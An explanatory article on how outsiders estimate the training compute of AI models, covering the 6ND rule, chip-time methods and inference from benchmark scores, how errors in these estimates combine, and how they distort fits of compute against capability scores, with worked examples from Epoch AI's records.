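# Measurement error in public estimates of AI training compute, and what it does to compute–capability fits

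## Training compute, capability scores and the line fitted between them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers have increased it very quickly since about 2010, and models trained with more compute have generally done better on tests of ability. To show this relationship, researchers plot each model's training compute on the horizontal axis and its test score on the vertical axis, then fit a line or curve through the points. The result is a compute–capability fit. The statistics are simple, but the data are weak. Most leading developers do not disclose their compute figures, so many of the horizontal positions are outsiders' estimates, some of them uncertain by a factor of ten or more. The test scores also contain errors.

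### Counting operations

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and an architecture, which determines how those numbers combine with an input to produce an output. During training, a computer feeds the model text split into tokens (words or fragments of words), compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and changes the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the number of operations performed over this whole process. Nearly all of these are currently floating-point operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, so the usual unit is the FLOP. The FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. An Nvidia A100 chip has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, and at that speed it would perform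 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

Someone who knows the model but not the chips can still work out the total. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a large public database of AI models, sets out the reasoning in its documentation. To use a parameter, the computer multiplies it by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. Passing one token forward through a model with N parameters therefore takes about 2N FLOP. Then comes a backward pass, in which the computer works out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much, or 4N. Each token thus costs 6N, and D tokens cost

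C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute. The rule omits some of the work, notably the attention operation, through which the model relates tokens to one another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI presented its model GPT-3, makes the same omission on the ground that attention typically takes less than a tenth of the total.

The omissions make little difference for Apertus, an open model trained at a Swiss supercomputing centre. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developers' more detailed count, in *Apertus* (2025), is 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 7% higher, a difference too small to see on the plots discussed here. The rule is good enough when N and D are both public, and serious error starts when one of them is missing.

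In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, so the right N is the number of active parameters, those the model uses for a given token. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, follows this convention in its compute estimates for open models. For a model with 400 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active for any one token, trained on 10 trillion tokens, the rule gives 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An outsider who knew only the total parameter count would estimate 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twenty times too high.

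Estimates also differ in which operations they include. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the main training run, known as pre-training, and leaving out later fine-tuning. In the cases they knew of in 2024, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute. The training-compute field in Epoch AI's database covers both. The choice hardly matters at 1%, but it would for a model whose developer used a lot of compute in the later stages.

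### The logarithmic axis

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022, whose training compute ranged from tens of thousands of FLOP to nearly 10²⁴. A linear axis cannot show such a range clearly. On a metre-long axis ending at Apertus's training compute, the figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) would put GPT-3, at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, less than five centimetres from zero, and the smallest model in the GPT-3 series about a thirtieth of a millimetre from zero.

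A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal ratios. Each factor of ten, or order of magnitude, takes up one unit, while a doubling takes up 0.30 of a unit and a tripling 0.48. On this axis, GPT-3 is at 23.5 and Apertus at 24.8. The scale also suits the errors, because an outsider's estimate tends to be wrong by some factor rather than by a fixed number of FLOP, and an error of a given factor has the same width anywhere on the axis. However, large errors can look small. On a plot that spans ten units, an error of half a unit looks modest, but it means the estimate is off by a factor of about three.

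### Benchmarks and indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking them, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, on which GPT-4 scored 86.4% and its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. A percentage score cannot exceed 100, so as models improve, their scores bunch near the top and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks reach this point within years or even months of their release. A single benchmark therefore cannot be the vertical axis of a plot that covers a decade of models.

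The remedy Ho and colleagues propose is a capability index, one score that combines many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew out of this work and combines 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count. Its method, as Epoch AI explains, comes from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an unknown capability A and each benchmark an unknown difficulty B and steepness k, and the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

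expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − B)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should get half marks on it. The statistician estimates all the A's, B's and k's together, and models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place easy and hard tests on one scale. The calculation does not use compute. If it did, fitting the index against compute would be partly circular.

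The units are arbitrary. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, on its medium setting, scores 150. A 20-point gap is therefore the gap between those two models, and a score of 150 has meaning only in such comparisons.

Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others, which is a fair reason to use a single index of capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports that, across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation between two of them is 0.73, or 0.68 when the two belong to different subject categories. But 0.73 is some way short of 1, and a different selection of benchmarks would move individual models up or down. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI models, shows how the choice of index can affect results. Its three main findings all held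 when the ECI was replaced with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of answers, but one failed on another composite index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. The audit also repeats Epoch AI's warning that a narrow model may get a low ECI score while being very capable in its own field.

### Slope, correlation and R²

With an index on the vertical axis and the logarithm of compute on the horizontal one, the simplest fit is a straight line:

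score = a + b × log₁₀(C)

The slope b is the number of points the fitted score rises with each tenfold increase in compute. If b is 10, a model with ten times the compute of another scores 10 points higher on average, and one with twice the compute scores about 3 points higher. The correlation r, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how tightly the data points cluster around a straight line. For a line with one explanatory variable, R² is the square of r and gives the share of the variance in scores that the line accounts for. A correlation of 0.8 means an R² of 0.64, which leaves 36% of the variance unexplained.

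Two fits can have similar slopes but quite different R² values. Sevilla and colleagues fitted the logarithm of compute against publication date, using the same arithmetic as a compute–capability fit. For all 98 systems from 2010 to 2022, they found that compute doubled every 5.6 months, with an R² of 0.70. For the 79 systems from 2016 onwards, the doubling time was 6.7 months, but R² was only 0.33. One reason is that a shorter span of dates leaves less variation for the line to explain. Another is that the later years mixed ordinary models with a group of exceptionally large ones, and excluding these raised R² to 0.48. R² therefore depends on the sample, and two plots with equally good measurements can have quite different values because one covers a wider range.

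Some scatter would remain even if every measurement were perfect. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied 77 open models from 21 families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. They extracted a general capability score from a set of standard benchmarks and calculated compute as 6ND wherever they could find N and D. Within each family, the score rose in a nearly straight line with log compute, with R² above 0.9. Each family had its own intercept and slope because some developers get more capability than others from the same compute, a difference known as algorithmic efficiency. When all the families are plotted together, these real differences appear as vertical scatter. The R² values deserve some caution because an open family typically has only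 three to five sizes, and a line can easily fit so few points closely.

### How disclosure shrank

OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper included an appendix that derived each model's training compute from its parameter and token counts. As late as 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* could list parameters, tokens and compute for GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher and Chinchilla. It also gave a compute total for Google's PaLM of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times that of GPT-3.

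OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* marked a turning point in disclosure in March 2023, when it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. The report also contains some of the best published compute–performance fits. OpenAI trained small models by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, fitted a curve to their loss (a measure of error in predicting text), and predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy. It predicted success rates on most of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, nearly as well, although GPT-4 fell short of the prediction on the easiest group of problems. The plots give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's own, so a reader can see that the curve fits but cannot assign a FLOP figure to any point on it.

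Later documentation did not restore what was missing. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, describes the record for the more recent ones as a fragmented mixture of system cards, launch posts and model pages. The change extends well beyond OpenAI. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 items of disclosure and found an average of about 40, down from 58 the year before, though they had rewritten most of the items in between, so the two averages are not directly comparable. Only IBM and the enterprise software firm Writer disclosed the compute of their final training run. AI21 Labs had given a figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave none in 2025. The developers of the models that probably used the most compute were the least open about it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OpenAI,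 Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models, so the inputs to 6ND are missing as well as the compute figure itself. The estimates are therefore weakest at the right-hand end of the plot, where a few points can change the slope of the fitted line.

It is harder to say how many models this affects. Epoch AI's *AI models* page calls a model notable if it advanced the state of the art, was highly cited, was widely used, was historically important or cost more than a million dollars to develop. The database's documentation does not break down compute coverage for notable models, but as of November 2026 it lists a training-compute value for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in the whole database, or 38%. That 38% includes Epoch AI's own estimates, so the share with a figure from the developer must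 be smaller. Secrecy does not explain all of the other 62%, because the database goes back to 1950 and many obscure or early papers never reported a total.

### Who uses the fits

Researchers use compute–capability fits to measure progress, so they need a trustworthy slope. If a new model scores above older models with the same compute, the gap is evidence of better algorithmic efficiency, and Ho and colleagues use such comparisons to estimate how fast efficiency improves. Officials rely on the relationship when they write a compute threshold into law, and they need to know which side of the threshold a particular model falls on. In the European Union's AI Act, for example, a developer takes on extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler defend the practice, arguing that compute tracks capability, and through it risk, and that a developer can estimate compute before training starts. They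 also call compute an imperfect proxy, suitable only as a first filter.

Both have to contend with the same scatter, and a little algebra separates its sources. Let e be the amount by which a model's true capability departs from the line, u the error in its recorded log compute, and v the error in its recorded score. Then

recorded score = a + b × (recorded log compute) + (e + v − bu)

The plot shows only the sum in the last bracket. If the slope is 10 points per order of magnitude and an outsider overestimates an ordinary model's compute threefold, the model will appear 4.8 points below the line, where a model from an inefficient developer would also appear. The plot alone therefore cannot show how much of the scatter is real difference between models and how much is error in either axis.

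## How outside trackers estimate undisclosed compute and set error bars

The error in recorded compute, written u above, depends on where the record came from. If a developer publishes a total, Epoch AI copies it into its database. If not, Epoch AI's staff try to estimate one. *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, describes three ways to do this. Staff can count operations from the model's design and training data, multiply chip-time by chip speed, or infer compute from the model's benchmark scores, based on how much compute usually goes with similar scores.

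### Counting operations

The 6ND rule is a shortcut for the first method, which in full counts operations layer by layer. A layer that links 1,024 inputs to 4,096 outputs has about 4.2 million connections and, at two operations per connection, uses 8.4 million FLOP per token on the forward pass. Epoch AI applies this method to the original transformer, the 2017 design from which today's language models descend. Its layers together use 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token on the forward pass, or 9.3 × 10⁸ with the backward pass included. Its developers trained it for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens, for a total of 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

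The short rule is less accurate here. The transformer has 213 million parameters, so 6ND gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 37% higher than the layer-by-layer count. About 62 million of those parameters are in tables that convert words into lists of numbers, and looking up a row takes no arithmetic. Excluding them lowers the estimate to 6.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the tables hold a tiny share of the parameters, so the discrepancy nearly disappears.

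Mistakes about D, the number of tokens the model processes in training, can be larger. D exceeds the size of the dataset if the developer goes through the data more than once. Four passes over 2 trillion tokens make 8 trillion, so an estimator who misses the repetition will get a quarter of the true value. Epoch AI has the number of passes for only 22% of the models in its database.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because estimating compute from hardware usually requires guessing the chips' utilization. But counting requires both N and D, and the leading developers now tend to withhold both.

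### Chip-time, speed and utilisation

The second method needs no knowledge of the model at all:

C = number of chips × seconds of training × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI estimates that it is typically 30–50% for large runs spread over many chips.

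Its example is ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that generates images. OpenAI wrote that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the equivalent of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips running for a day. It did not give the number format, that is, how many bits the chips used to store each number. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, as was usual for a large company at the time, for which the V100's peak speed is 125 trillion FLOP per second. It also assumed a utilisation of 0.3. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

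2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI supplied the chip-time and the type of chip, and Epoch AI supplied the other inputs. A utilisation of 0.5 would have given an estimate of 1.35 × 10²² FLOP.

Trackers can use both methods for a few models. Meta reported that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 took 1,720,320 hours on A100 chips. At 40% utilisation, that is 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's notes, while 6ND with 2 trillion tokens gives 8.4 × 10²³, or 9% more. Agreement this close is to be expected when a developer publishes everything, and it is little evidence of how accurate estimates are for models whose developers publish nothing.

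Sometimes estimators have only the cost of a training run to work from. They divide it by the hourly price of a chip to get chip-hours, then calculate compute from those. Epoch AI did this for Mistral Large, using the rental prices of the cloud company Scaleway. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it had only Anthropic's remark that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which it derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The single figure on its list, 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is close to the middle of that range on a logarithmic axis, and a plot of that figure alone omits the ninefold range around it.

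### Working back from benchmark scores

When neither the design nor the hardware is public, Epoch AI turns to performance. It collects models that have both known compute and published scores, and for each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve of score against log compute. It then reads the curve backwards. The curve has the form that the ECI uses, with x, the log₁₀ of compute, in place of capability, and m, the value of x at half marks, in place of difficulty. If k is again the steepness and p is the score as a fraction, the inverse is

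x = m + (1/k) × ln(p / (1 − p))

Each benchmark yields its own value of x for the undisclosed model, and the estimate is the median over all of them.

Estimating compute from a benchmark score is much less stable than predicting the score from compute. On an invented benchmark with m = 24 and k = 2, a model that scores 80% gets an estimate of 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and two more points raise the estimate by 16%. For a model that scores 95%, two more points raise it by 84%. The curve is almost flat near the top of a benchmark, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in compute. Taking the median over many benchmarks helps, but less so for the strongest models, which are near the top on several of them at once. The curves are also fitted to little data. The Epoch AI study that introduced them described its datasets as typically having tens of points per task.

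The curve gives the compute that a typical model in the sample would need to reach a given score, so it overestimates compute for developers with more efficient algorithms. To reduce this error, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because it thought closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably even more efficient. It then tested the procedure by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. One of the largest errors was for DeepSeek-V2, an efficient model from a Chinese laboratory, for which the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure. The test is useful but a little generous, because it can include only models with known compute, whereas the procedure is meant for developers who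 keep their methods secret.

Epoch AI did not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do a lot of extra computation when they answer and so may score higher than their training compute would suggest. It also did not use the method to infer Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute, because that model came out later than the others and a curve fitted to older models would probably give too high an estimate.

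Epoch AI warns that anyone studying how benchmarks relate to compute should exclude these estimates, since they already incorporate benchmark scores. If a developer has found a way to get high scores from little compute, the true point lies far above the fitted line, but the estimate will overstate compute by just enough to put the point near the line. This is outcome-linked error, meaning error in estimated compute that is correlated with the capability score, and it can make a fit look better than it is.

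The database has a field for the estimation method, so researchers can filter such models out, but the filter may miss some cases. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2, Epoch AI combined benchmark inference with evidence about hardware. Inflection-2.5's developer said the model had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch AI listed 1.0 × 10²⁵ instead, because the older Inflection-2 had used that much and the newer model beat it on a range of benchmarks. Benchmark scores therefore affected the estimate even though Epoch AI did not use a curve to calculate it. Any error in the GPT-4 estimate would also have carried over to the 8.4 × 10²⁴ figure.

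### What an outsider has to guess

Utilisation causes the least error of the missing inputs to the hardware method. If an estimator assumes 40%, the estimate will be a third too high when the truth is 30% and a fifth too low when it is 50%. Estimators nearly always have to assume a figure, because Epoch AI has one for just 63 of its 3,731 models. Definitions of utilisation also differ. Some count only the operations that contribute to the trained model, while others count everything the chips do, including work that never affects the result. An estimator who uses the second kind of figure will overstate training compute.

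The number format can matter more, because chips work faster with shorter numbers. An H100, the Nvidia chip behind many recent models, can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for one week on one V100 but didn't report the number format. Epoch AI estimates that this omission alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. The format affects only the hardware method, because Epoch AI counts each operation as one, whether it is 8-bit or 32-bit.

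In operation counting, the weak points are the counts of active parameters and tokens. Confusing total with active parameters can throw an estimate off by a factor of twenty, as in the earlier mixture-of-experts example. Vague disclosures also cause errors. Epoch AI mentions developers who say only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points. If "trillions" could mean anything from 2 to 20 trillion, the compute estimate also has a tenfold range.

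Two estimators with identical facts can also reach different totals if they disagree about which stages of training to include. The stages after pre-training can now add far more than the 1% that was once usual. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) dates the change to about September 2024, when developers began to put reasoning models through much more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that this later training added between 1% and 30% to the compute of the underlying model for OpenAI's first reasoning models. Epoch AI also quotes an estimate that such compute was growing tenfold every four months, though it did not expect that pace to last much more than a year. If the later stages ever use as much compute as pre-training, an estimate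 that omits them will be half the true total.

A developer may use a large model to write synthetic training data for a small one, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the small model's total should then include the compute that went into the large one. If the small model took 10²⁵ FLOP and the large one 10²⁶, the total is either 1.0 × 10²⁵ or 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an elevenfold difference that comes only from the choice of counting rule. Epoch AI is clearer about failed and experimental runs. It excludes them and counts only the final run, so its figures are lower than the total compute the developer used to create the model. This doesn't distort a compute–capability fit as long as every point follows the same convention.

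### Adding up the errors

Suppose a company releases a model and publishes nothing about its training. Press reports suggest a cluster of 15,000 to 60,000 H100 chips and a run of "a few months", which an estimator interprets as 50 to 200 days. The estimator treats each range as a 90% interval and takes its midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

| Input | Range | Middle | Error factor | Error in log₁₀ units |
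|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 15,000–60,000 | 30,000 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| Days of training | 50–200 | 100 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| Utilisation | 30–50% | 38.7% | 1.29 | 0.11 |

An H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is about 989 trillion FLOP per second. Multiplying the middle values gives

30,000 × 100 × 86,400 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.387 ≈ 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The inputs multiply, so their logarithms add, and so do the errors in those logarithms. If all three inputs were too high at once, the total error would be 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.11 = 0.71 units, or a factor of about five. That would be bad luck. When errors are independent, some push the estimate up while others push it down, and the usual rule is to square them, add the squares and take the square root:

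√(0.30² + 0.30² + 0.11²) ≈ 0.44

The combined error of 0.44 in log₁₀ units is a factor of 2.75, which gives an interval from 3.6 × 10²⁵ to 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two large errors account for nearly all of it. Knowing the utilisation exactly would only reduce the combined error to 0.43, so an estimator would do better to research the cluster's size.

The rule assumes the errors are independent, which may not hold. If the chip count and the run length both come from one badly informed source, they may be wrong in the same direction, and the true interval is then wider than the rule gives. If the estimator split a reliable figure for total chip-hours into chips and days, an overestimate of chips comes with an underestimate of days, and the errors cancel.

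The rule does not suit choices between alternatives well either. The company may have used 8-bit numbers, which would double the estimate at the same utilisation, and reinforcement learning may have added another 30%. Together these would raise the central estimate to about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An interval that allows for both or neither being true runs from 3.6 × 10²⁵ to 7.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of 4.4 either side of its middle.

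### The confidence labels

Epoch AI does not publish a calculation like this for every model, but it gives each record one of three confidence labels. According to its *Changelog*, each label has stood for a 90% interval since June 2024. The true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the recorded value for Confident records, 10 for Likely records and 31 for Speculative records. These intervals are about ±0.5, ±1 and ±1.5 on a base-10 log scale. If the errors follow a bell curve on that scale, their standard deviations are about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

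Epoch AI labels each estimate by which parts are uncertain and by how much. A record is Confident if the developer reported the values directly, or reported enough to calculate them with no assumptions beyond a utilisation in the normal range. Further ambiguity, like MedBERT's missing number format, can move it to Likely. Speculative is typically for estimates based almost entirely on credible ranges for things the developer never reported, such as the hardware and the length of the run.

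The invented model would therefore probably be labeled Speculative, with a factor of 31, although the arithmetic above gave 4.4. The wider interval can still make sense, as GPT-4 shows. Epoch AI labels GPT-4 Speculative because its estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP relies on second-hand reports about hardware and duration. A factor of 31 either way gives an interval from 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The lower end is only about twice GPT-3's compute, and the upper end is above the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a much later model. If the reports are roughly accurate, this interval is far too wide. It is reasonable only as an allowance for the reports being wrong, which no calculation from the reported numbers can include.

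Epoch AI seems to trust the GPT-4 figure more than the label implies. Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP uses a separate scheme that grades entries as high-precision, low-precision or speculative. GPT-4 is graded low-precision, the middle grade, and counted as above the threshold.

Each record also has a single label for training compute, parameter count and dataset size, which describes whichever of these is the most uncertain. Epoch AI notes that this is usually compute. When it is not, as with a developer who reports compute exactly but is vague about data, the label makes the compute figure look less certain than it is. The widths are round steps of half an order of magnitude, and Epoch AI's staff choose among them by weighing assumptions. Epoch AI did not fit the widths to the errors in past estimates, so a researcher who enters 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 into a statistical model is relying on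 informed opinion about the errors.

### Recent frontier models

Epoch AI has published two different estimates of the training compute for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. In its spending analysis, Epoch AI said it had better evidence about the cluster and the duration than about the FLOP. Partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, it estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days, with both ranges going from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The middle of both ranges, at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, gives 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, about a quarter of that. Even the smallest cluster, the shortest run and 30% utilisation would give 9.2 × 10²⁵. The hardware figure looks more trustworthy because it starts from physical evidence, but a researcher who downloaded only the list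 would have placed one of the largest models of its time 0.6 log₁₀ units too low on the compute axis.

The final-run convention leaves out much of a developer's compute spending. In the same analysis, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. The final run of GPT-4.5, its largest model, cost about $390 million at the middle of Epoch AI's price range, or about 8% of that total.

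For GPT-5, Epoch AI gave a ranking instead of a number. It judged that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had focused on post-training, though the exact figures are uncertain. It roughly estimated that the new post-training techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. The ranking is informative, but it can't be plotted as a data point.

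Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. It started from what it knew of Grok 3 and scaled up in line with xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI calls "often vague". Its summary of key findings gives about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and describes the run as the largest known. Together, these figures imply that the chips ran at 57% of their 16-bit peak, above the range Epoch AI considers typical. At 40%, the same chip-time would yield 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But 5 × 10²⁶ is quite plausible if xAI did much of the work with 8-bit numbers. The difference is small by the standards of these estimates, and it comes from an assumption that a plotted point does not show.

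One guess can rest on another, as in Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch inferred the compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from benchmarks, supposed that Claude Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version of that model, and reasoned that the larger Opus 4 had probably taken between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It listed 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and marked the figure speculative.

Outside Epoch AI, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes compute estimates on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that the Opus 4 series began with a run of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov revised his guess in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), lowering his assumptions from 650 billion active parameters and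 120 training tokens per parameter to 450 billion and 60. Under the 6ND rule, the old assumptions give 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the new ones 7.3 × 10²⁵. When an estimator sets the number of tokens in proportion to the parameters, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so the two changes together divide the total by about four. Nesov also switched from 8-bit to 16-bit numbers and lowered the utilisation in his calculations that check a model's size against its price. With so many adjustable inputs, an estimator can fit almost any single disclosure, so the new guess deserves only slightly more confidence than the old one.

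Many models have no compute estimate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable models from 2023 that were new training runs, of which 44 had a compute value. Epoch AI gives no figure for some of the best-known models, including o1, o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and states only that their training probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute–capability fit has to leave such models out, and the omissions are not random, because they depend on how secretive the developer is and whether the benchmark method can handle that kind of model.

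### Other trackers

Epoch AI's numbers appear in many places, which can give a false impression that independent sources agree. For example, DataHub's *All AI Models* republishes Epoch's database. It has fields for lower and upper bounds on training compute, and where these are filled in, researchers should use them instead of the general label.

A few people, including Nesov and the analyst Alan Thompson, make their own estimates. On his LifeArchitect page on *Grok*, Thompson puts xAI's Grok-2 at about 600 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which implies 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP if all the parameters were active. Epoch AI estimated 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP from training time, hardware, and statements by xAI and Musk. The two estimates agree within a factor of two, which is somewhat encouraging. But independent trackers rely on the same launch events, leaks and interviews, so an error in one of those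 sources can bias all their estimates in the same direction.

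## How the estimates compare with figures developers disclosed

Researchers can judge the accuracy of a training compute estimate only if the developer later publishes something to compare it with. Developers have mostly done this for models whose compute was already easy to estimate. For the more secretive companies, the most informative evidence so far is a general statement that Anthropic made in December 2026, which gives no figure for any particular model.

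### The factor-of-two claim

In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues judged that most of the compute figures in their dataset were accurate within a factor of about two. That is ±0.30 on a base-10 log scale, tighter than the ±0.5 that Epoch AI now attaches to its Confident records. They based this on comparisons between estimation methods. If a paper described both the model and the hardware, an estimator could calculate compute once by counting operations and again by multiplying chip-time by chip speed, then compare the results.

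Comparing two methods reveals only the errors they do not share. If each method makes an independent error of the same typical size, the gap between their results will typically be √2 times that size on a log scale, so a typical gap of a factor of two means that each method alone is off by a factor of about 1.6. An error common to both methods cancels out of the gap. For example, if a paper describes a shorter training run than the one that produced the released model, both methods will give the same wrong answer, and their agreement will seem to confirm it.

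Estimates accurate to within a factor of two were good enough for Sevilla and colleagues to measure long-run trends in training compute. From 2010 to 2022 compute doubled every 5.6 months, so a twofold error moved a model by less than half a year along a twelve-year trend. Before 2010 compute doubled about every 20 months, so the same error moved a model by less than two years along a trend of nearly six decades. But a twofold error is too large for comparing two individual models. In a 2021 analysis that Sevilla and colleagues review, Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled, on the grounds that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017. If the AlphaGo Zero estimate was twice the true value, the real ratio was 3, and if it was half the true value, GPT-3 used less compute than AlphaGo Zero.

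The factor-of-two claim also dates from a time when developers published a lot about their models. The method comparison did not include estimates based on satellite images, rental prices or benchmark scores, so it does not support applying a factor of two to the closed models of 2025 and 2026.

### Models with published inputs

Meta documented Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024, well enough for an outsider to use both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives

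6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives Meta's own figure as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate matches this figure, but Meta very likely used the same rule to calculate it, so the match is limited evidence that the estimate is accurate.

Chip-hours are a more independent check. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours for the model and a utilisation of 38–43%. At 40%,

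(30.84 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is 16% above Meta's total. Even the lowest reported utilisation gives 4.2 × 10²⁵. The likely reason is that the chip-hours include time when the run had stopped or the chips were doing something else, while the utilisation figures describe training in progress. Spread over all the reported hours, Meta's total implies a utilisation of 35%.

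Estimating the compute with some of these facts withheld is a more revealing test. An outsider who knew only that Meta used about 16,000 H100s for "a few months" might have read that phrase as 50 to 200 days, with 100 as the central value. At 38.7% utilisation, the middle of the usual range, the estimate would have been 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 39% too high. The combined uncertainty in run length and utilisation is about a factor of two, so the true figure would have fallen well inside the interval. However, this example assumes the correct number of chips, which outsiders often don't know.

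A developer's own figure can also mislead. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, puts the training compute of its larger model at 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count is 7.0 × 10¹⁸, less than a third of that, and the gap is bigger than a Confident label allows. The Google researchers multiplied eight chips by 3.5 days and by an assumed speed of 9.5 trillion FLOP per second per chip, which is close to the chip's peak. If the chips ran at 30% of that speed, the total would be 6.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, almost exactly Epoch AI's count. The published figure was therefore closer to what the chips could have done in that time than to what they did. Researchers need to know how a developer calculated a disclosed total before treating it as the true value.

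### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, two co-founders of Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of capability, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and in many cases considerably less. Kaplan disclosed this in an article about measuring AI progress, and Sam McCandlish did so on X. McCandlish added that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models.

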